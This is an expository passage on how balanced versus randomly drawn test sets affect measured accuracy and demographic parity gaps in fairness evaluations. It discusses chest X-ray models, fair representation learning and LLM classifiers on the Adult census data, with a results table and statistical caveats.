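Researchers without the budget for new images often resample the ones they have. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) draws test sets from MIMIC-CXR in which demographic groups are the same size and disease prevalence is held constant, so that differences in prevalence aren't mistaken for differences in how well the software works. A program extracts the disease labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels still omit whatever the radiologists missed.

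Resampling can change whether features count as fair. In the earlier hospital example, dropping ill women from the test set created a parity gap for a perfect model. Parikh and colleagues prove a similar result for features. Features that contain no information about the group in one population can contain some in another where a group's rate of illness is different. Features that hide the group only among people with the same label still do so after such a change, as long as ill and healthy people in each group look the same as before. So a researcher who tests basic FRL on a rebalanced set may find leakage that the rebalancing created.

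*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared random and balanced test sets on the Adult census records. The balanced sets had equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. Each model was given a person's record in words, usually with 16 solved examples. The table gives results for four of the nine methods.

| Examples shown to the model | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, random | Parity gap, balanced | Parity gap, random |
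|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 78.5% | 14.3 points | 25.8 points |
| Half women, half high earners | 75.7% | 74.9% | 3.5 points | 13.2 points |
| The same mix, chosen by a search for fair and accurate sets | 67.3% | 82.9% | 4.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Only high-earning women, chosen by the same search | 70.7% | 84.2% | 8.3 points | 14.4 points |

The second method is the most accurate of the nine on the balanced set but among the least accurate on the random set. The last method, one of the least accurate on the balanced set, is the most accurate on the random set. A likely reason is that the methods found by the search seldom predict a high income, which lowers their accuracy when half of the people have one but helps when most people don't.

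Every method in the table has a larger parity gap on the random set. The gap is 138 per cent larger on average across the eight methods that use examples and the tests by sex and by race. The study concludes that balanced test sets make these methods look better than they are, and recommends testing on realistic mixes of people. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know how the software would affect real applicants.

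But part of the difference comes from the test sets rather than the methods. In a version of Adult where 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have high incomes, a perfect model has a parity gap of 20 points on a random sample and none on a balanced one. The gap in true positive rates compares only high earners, so it should not depend on the share of high earners in each group. Between men and women, this gap was nearly the same on the balanced sets (9.3 points) as on the random ones (8.9 points).

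The gap between racial groups rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but most of that rise could be noise, because a random draw of 512 people contains few high earners from the smaller groups. Even among women, who are a third of the dataset, there would be only about 20 high earners, so a true positive rate of 60 per cent would be uncertain by more than 20 points.

Neither kind of test set corrects for the underpayment of women, because both use the incomes in the census records.
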